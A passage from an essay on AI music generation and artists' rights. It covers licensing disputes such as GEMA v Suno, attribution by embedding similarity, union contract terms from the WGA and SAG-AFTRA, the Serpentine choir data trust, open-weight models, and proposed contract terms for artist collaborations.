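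The protests continued as Suno grew. The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message Directly* (2026) describes a plane towing a "SAY NO TO SUNO" banner over an investors' conference in June.

Critics had a more concrete success in Germany. On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, in its case against Suno. The court found Suno liable for songs its models had memorised and for infringing outputs, Constantin reports, and held that it could rule on training done in the United States. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in Boston that September. The Munich judgment does not establish whether Suno's newer models also infringe copyright, because version 6 came out after the ruling.

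### What licensed training guarantees

Both large companies and start-ups increasingly advertise their AI music tools as ethical or responsible, as McEvoy (2026) observes in *Guilt-free AI?*. If a company truthfully describes its tool as "licensed", someone with the legal right to grant permission did so, usually for money. That is a clear improvement on copying music without asking, and it reduces the risk that a court will make the tool unavailable after musicians have come to rely on it.

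But the person who gave permission may not be the person who made the music. Consent can be indirect, as when Google relies partly on its terms of service for the right to train Flow Music's model. CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* points out that musicians have clicked "agree" on many services over the years. Someone who uploaded a song to reach listeners may not have expected to help train a song generator. Google used stock audio and MIDI for Magenta RealTime 2, which gives a clearer chain of permission, but whether the musicians expected this use still depends on their contracts with the stock library.

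It can also be hard to find out what music a licensed model was trained on. Brody said that version 6 was trained from scratch on data that included nothing from Universal or Sony. But Constantin found that Suno's announcement gave no details of which catalogues it used or how much music they contained. News reports differ too. ArtistDirect describes training data from Warner, BMG and Believe, while Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that the model was trained on Warner's music and user data, and that music from BMG and Believe is now being added.

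Axios also reports that Suno used what it had learned about people's preferences from its earlier models. People formed those preferences by listening to songs those models generated after training on music without permission. The new dataset doesn't include the old recordings, and their remaining influence may be small. But some of the benefit of the earlier training has probably carried over, and retiring the old models doesn't pay anyone for that benefit.

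A licence does not stop a model from memorising a song or competing with the musicians it learned from. A licensed product also does not resolve a company's other disputes, and Stability still faced copyright cases when the record companies invested. A musician choosing a tool would learn more from a list of the licensed catalogues, an explanation of who consented and a payment formula than from a description of the tool as "ethical".

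### Finding the songs behind an output

Researchers hope that attribution, which links a generated song to the training songs that influenced it, could make payment fairer. *Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo, 2024) presents a method for finding training music that sounds similar to a model's output, meant to help users avoid unknowingly copying or appropriating someone's work.

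Their method compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of audio. A common measure of similarity between two embeddings, a and b, is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom line treats each list as an arrow and corrects for its length. Suppose an output has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), song A has (0.6, 0.8) and song B has (1, 0). All three have length 1. The output's similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 to song A and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 to song B, so song A would appear first in a list of likely influences.

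AI-tribution, a tool tested with 26 participants, shows users the training songs closest to an output. A songwriter could listen to them and change a melody that sounds too familiar, or discover the musicians whose work resembles the output. Unlike a general promise of responsible training, the tool gives users some information about the training data while they can still act on it. But the study is too small to show how an industry should divide its money.

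A song can resemble a model's output without having had much influence on it. Both may be slow piano ballads, for example, while the model learned the harmony from thousands of other songs. As Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* explains, attribution means looking for a causal link between the training data and the result. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without that song and see how the output changes. Doing this for every song in a large catalogue would cost far too much, so researchers need approximations.

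The choice of formula can determine who gets paid. If a service divides $1 between songs A and B in proportion to their similarity scores of 0.96 and 0.80, song A receives about 55 cents and song B about 45. If it pays only the closest match, song A receives the whole dollar. Music Business Worldwide's *What does an attribution engine actually do?* warns that there is no agreed way to weigh similarity against causal influence, and that large AI platforms have said little publicly about developing attribution.

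Payment is easier when the user chooses the source. When a fan remixes a particular track, the service can record whose music was used and pay for it. That should help the artists who join Universal's platform with ElevenLabs, especially the famous ones whose songs fans want to remix. But the fan's choice does not identify the musicians whose recordings were used to train the model to generate convincing drum parts or in-tune vocals.

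## Which arrangements give artists a binding say?

Musicians can still demand payment, or a right to refuse, as a group when attribution can't identify them. They have a binding say if a company needs their agreement before it goes ahead, or if they can make it stop or pay when it ignores them. Union contracts give American screenwriters and performers this power over several uses of AI. Shared control of a dataset can give it to the people who made the recordings. Open weights instead let artists use or change their own copy of a model without the company's agreement.

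| Arrangement | Say over the output | Say over the tool | Say over the terms | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union contract | Writers can refuse to use AI, and performers can refuse many uses of their likeness | None | Some minimum pay, and notice of some training licences | The union, through arbitration |
| Shared control of a dataset | Little | Little | Who may use the recordings, and for what | The body that holds the rights |
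| Open weights | A great deal, over the artist's own work | The right to change it, for those with the skills | None over the original training data | Nobody has to, once the artist has a copy |

### Screenwriters and performers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents US screenwriters. Its contract with the studios runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030, and 90.38% of those who voted approved it (WGA, 2026). The contract keeps the AI rules that writers won in 2023. A studio can't require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT, and must tell writers if material it gives them contains AI-generated text. WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that a studio can't hand over a generated screenplay and pay only for a rewrite, because the person who rewrites it counts as its first writer. This removes one financial reason for generating the first draft.

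Writers have much less power over training. Under the contract wording in WGA (2026), a studio that licenses scripts to train an AI system must notify the Guild and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence and any payment. This applies only if an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and the system is commercially available to the public, so a studio that trained a private model on its own scripts would not have to give notice. The clause sets no deadline for the notice and gives the Guild no veto, so it combines informing and consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The Guild still reserves the right to argue that its contract or the law forbids training on writers' work.

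Performers have a stronger right to refuse. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, has a contract that runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030, and members approved it with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported. Much of its AI section concerns digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a particular performer's voice or likeness. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several changes:

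- Studios could previously use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking. For productions that start filming on or after July 1, 2027, they will need the performer's consent.
- A replica made from existing footage now has the same protection as one made by scanning the performer.
- Studios can't use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without this rule, replicas could weaken the union's main source of pressure.
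- Studios can still alter a performance without fresh consent if they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". But "scripted" now means a script the performer had received by the last day they performed the scene, so a studio can't write a new line afterwards and treat it as agreed.

Consent offers no protection against a "synthetic", a generated character that looks human but does not resemble any identifiable performer. The studios agreed that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with a digital replica. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities", which should make the test hard to pass. That is plausible, but "significant additional value"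 is vague, and an arbitrator may have to decide what it means.

If the studios break these commitments, the union can seek damages greater than a human performer's pay. If damages were capped at that pay, a studio could still profit from breaking the agreement. For example, if a role would have paid an actor $20,000 and using a synthetic performer saved the studio $50,000 in total, the studio would still gain $30,000 after paying the maximum damages.

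These contracts cover work for the studios that sign them. They do not give writers or actors a vote on how an AI company designs its models, and they do not help an illustrator with private clients or a songwriter who releases their own music.

### Fifteen choirs and one dataset

For the exhibition *The Call*, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a book of songs and vocal exercises and recorded 15 British community choirs singing them. They worked with researchers from IRCAM and engineers from Stability AI to train choral models on the recordings. The exhibition opened in autumn 2024 at Serpentine, a public art institution in London.

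Hundreds of singers had contributed recordings, so Serpentine set up what it calls a trusted data intermediary to manage them on the singers' behalf. The team consisted of curators, legal experts and an independent data steward, who was the choirs' main contact. The steward explained the training process in online meetings, then asked the singers what they would allow. Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024) report the results in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*. They ran the experiment themselves, with Jennifer Ding as the steward.

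Of the singers surveyed, 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with other people training one. Many singers' consent therefore depended on who would use the recordings, which a record company's blanket opt-in would not capture. Some singers also disliked having their singing called "data", which they described as "dehumanising".

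The team then used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and software groups those who vote alike. Two of the three groups opposed public sharing and commercial use, while the third was more permissive. Even so, 90% of voters would share the dataset with people who followed its licence. Only 37 people, a small share of the singers, voted, and they cast just over 700 votes, or about 19 each.

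Serpentine turned these preferences into legal documents. Its company signs contracts on the choirs' behalf, and an agreement with the singers covers permitted uses, credit and payment. Solo singers, whose voices could identify them, can authorise the company to exercise their data protection rights. The project's papers often put "trust" in quotation marks, and these arrangements rest mainly on contracts.

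The public licence from Serpentine (2025) largely follows the vote. People may train models on the recordings for their own non-commercial art, research or private use, but may not pass the recordings on or extract the soloists. Anyone who publishes a model trained on them must let others use it on similar non-commercial terms. Serpentine can end the licence if a user breaks it.

The choirs have less control over later decisions. Anyone who wants to use the recordings commercially must ask Serpentine, which "may either grant or withhold" permission. The public licence does not require Serpentine to ask the choirs first, although its separate agreement with the singers may limit what it can approve. When a licence ends, the user must delete the recordings, but no clause requires them to delete models they have already trained. A published model is even harder to recall, because the licence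 it must carry can't be withdrawn from people who comply with it.

*The Call* therefore gave the singers a say over the terms, while Herndon, Dryhurst and the engineers designed the models. One general reason singers lose influence is that they usually contribute at a single event, while others decide on licensing and access (*Revising research practices for singing data collection*, 2026). A steward who stays in contact can reduce this problem, but a yearly vote on new uses would give the choirs more power.

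### Keeping a copy of the model

Open weights give artists independence without any negotiation. Shortly after releasing Magenta RealTime 2, Google's team took it to a hackathon at Berklee College in Boston and asked participants to build new instruments or live experiences, and they completed 20 projects. The winners included a game for practising jazz improvisation and a program that composes soundtracks for comics (Magenta, 2026). Others built a practice companion and a loop station. Within a month, programmers had adapted the model for iPhones and Windows computers and were exploring gesture control.

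At a summer school in Florence, participants connected the model to sensors that measured brain activity. Software estimated the wearer's emotional state and turned it into chord progressions for the model to follow. A company might never build an instrument like that for the mass market.

These projects show that open weights let people build instruments, but they don't show whether the instruments are good or whether musicians kept playing them. Magenta also chose which projects to publicise. Open weights mainly benefit people who can program or who know someone who can. When the model was released, Google DeepMind listed support for fine-tuning it on a musician's own catalogue as "coming soon".

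The licence lets people use, change and share the weights if they credit the source, and Google claims no rights in the music they generate. But Google had chosen the training music before the release, and open release gives the people who recorded it no say. It can even leave them with less control, because a company can retrain or withdraw a model on its own servers but can't recall thousands of downloaded copies. The same licence may therefore help an artist who wants to keep a tool at the expense of a choir that wants to withdraw its voice.

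Herndon and Dryhurst have tried to avoid this conflict by choosing different training material. Their 2025 exhibition in Berlin included Public Diffusion, an image model trained entirely on public-domain work, according to KW (2025), the art centre that hosted the exhibition. This approach works for old pictures, but it would leave very little material for training a model of contemporary music.

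### Between the general model and the single application

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) propose giving communities power in a different place. They argue that public involvement in foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt for many tasks, runs into a "participatory ceiling", a limit on what participants can decide. In one example, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a language model. The developers kept principles with broad agreement and dropped divisive ones. The participants could not decide what other data the model learned from, how people would use it, or whether Anthropic should build it.

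The problem is partly that companies have little incentive to share control, and partly that a general model has to serve everyone. Each group therefore competes with many others for one developer's attention, and often has to discuss abstract principles. A high-school teacher can say much more about a tutoring program in their own classroom than about whether AI should be "respectful".

Suresh and colleagues therefore add two layers above the foundation, named after the parts of a floor. The "subfloor" holds shared data, adapted models and rules for one field, and a union, charity or community group could own it. The "surface" is a particular application. They illustrate this with medicine, journalism and finance, but it can also work for a choral music tool:

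| Layer | What it contains | Who decides | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | A general music model | The developer | What the original model learns from |
| Subfloor | Choral recordings, a model fine-tuned on them, a licence and a complaints process | An association of choirs | Who may use the recordings, and what singers receive |
| Surface | A plugin that lets arrangers hear a draft | The choirs and arrangers who use it | Whether to use AI at all, and which controls to include |

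Suppose the model sings Welsh badly. The developer of the general model may have more urgent problems, and the plugin's maker may not have enough Welsh recordings. The association could collect recordings from several Welsh choirs and retrain the shared choral model, which would improve every plugin that uses it. It could also refuse to license the recordings for advertisements, and every plugin maker would have to follow that rule.

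The association could also bargain with the foundation model's developer. In the journalism example, a union for media workers helps writers and publishers license their work together and demand its removal from existing datasets. Suresh and colleagues suggest supporting this with SILO, a method that keeps some material out of training and in a separate store that the model uses when it generates text. A musical equivalent would let a choir remove a recording without retraining the model.

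This is a convincing answer to the problem of scale, since singers can make better decisions about choral software than about AI in general. But Suresh and colleagues' case studies are hypothetical, and they admit that a company could take over a subfloor or use it for participation-washing. A subfloor for "all musicians" would be nearly as remote from individual musicians as the company whose power it was meant to limit. The association would also have no control over the data already used to train the general model.

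*The Call* is useful evidence because it put into practice something close to the data part of a subfloor, with pooled recordings, a common licence and a legal body to enforce that licence.

### Cost, speed and representation

Sharing decisions with artists costs more than holding a feedback session. *The Call* required a steward, curators, lawyers from two firms and visits to 15 choirs, and a research grant helped support the steward. Few groups of artists could pay for that. A subfloor spreads the cost over many applications, and electing representatives reduces it further. Google DeepMind paid comedians £100 an hour. At that rate, paying 200 musicians to attend four two-hour meetings a year would cost £160,000. Paying a committee of ten would cost £8,000, although the other 190 musicians would need a way to vote its members out.

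Companies may also object that artists would slow them down. A contract that lasts until 2030 will outlive many AI models, but unions have ways to act between negotiations. The WGA can call for meetings with each studio at least twice a year. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) describes mandatory, regular meetings with producers so that the two sides don't have to wait for the next contract.

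Deadlines help too. If a studio transfers ownership of a digital replica, it stays responsible for the performer's protections unless the union approves the new owner, and the union has 21 days to reply. Artists and an AI company could set the same deadline for approving a new training use. Waiting three weeks for every bug fix would be impractical, so the artists' approval should be required only for a few major decisions.

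It is harder to say who should represent artists without a union. Collecting societies already act for many songwriters. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) describes the German society GEMA's win against Suno as its second in a year, after a ruling against OpenAI that is under appeal. But GEMA also represents publishers, whose interests can differ from songwriters', and does not represent session singers or illustrators.

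Artists in those fields could form associations or data co-operatives. A policy brief from King's College London suggests that governments could support bargaining bodies for particular sectors and test such co-operatives. Any new body should publish how many people voted and let members refuse a use the majority accepts. Otherwise, 37 active members could end up deciding for hundreds.

### When a company can go elsewhere

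The strongest practical objection is that a company can reject the artists' terms and use other material. A general music model doesn't depend on any single choir, so a small group that refuses to license its recordings may protect them without changing the model.

Artists have more leverage when the company needs something specific. A studio can't finish a series with the same lead actor if that actor refuses, while a company that wants "a female voice" has thousands of alternatives. SAG-AFTRA's rules on synthetics are important because they limit companies' alternatives to hiring an actor. Court rulings can do the same for musicians by making it riskier to train on music without permission. If a company can still buy suitable music from a library, artists may get better terms by offering what the library lacks, such as separate tracks for each instrument, unusual techniques or regular advice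 on the results.

### Terms for a collaboration

Artists who join an early-access programme usually have little leverage, but a company that really wants their help could agree to terms like these:

| Subject | What the contract could require |
|---|---|
| Pay | An hourly fee for testing and meetings, even if the artist never uses the finished tool, and a separate fee for recordings or images |
| Credit | The artist's name beside features they proposed, if they want it, and no suggestion that they approve of the training data |
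| Freedom to criticise | Confidentiality only for unreleased features and security details, ending at release, with no company approval of opinions |
| Outputs and fine-tuned models | No company claim to the artist's outputs, and no use of a model trained on their work for other customers without separate consent |
| Requests | A written reply within 30 days that accepts, refuses or postpones each request and gives a reason |

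Credit may need to go to a group. In the choirs' survey, more than 92% wanted credit for their choir and 34% wanted it for themselves. Artists should also receive a copy of any model fine-tuned on their work. If the company can't share the copy because the underlying model is secret, it could promise to delete the fine-tuned version on request.

Requiring the company to reply in writing to artists' recommendations makes them harder to ignore, but the company can still refuse them all. Artists share the decision only if the contract also names the choices that need both sides' agreement, such as training on the participants' work, releasing a model trained on it and using their names in advertising. An independent arbitrator should be able to delay a release or award damages larger than the fee the company avoided paying.

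The same obligations should apply to anyone who buys or licenses the model. Otherwise a buyer can take the model and reject the conditions that came with it, as Aftonbladet did with UTOPIA's system.
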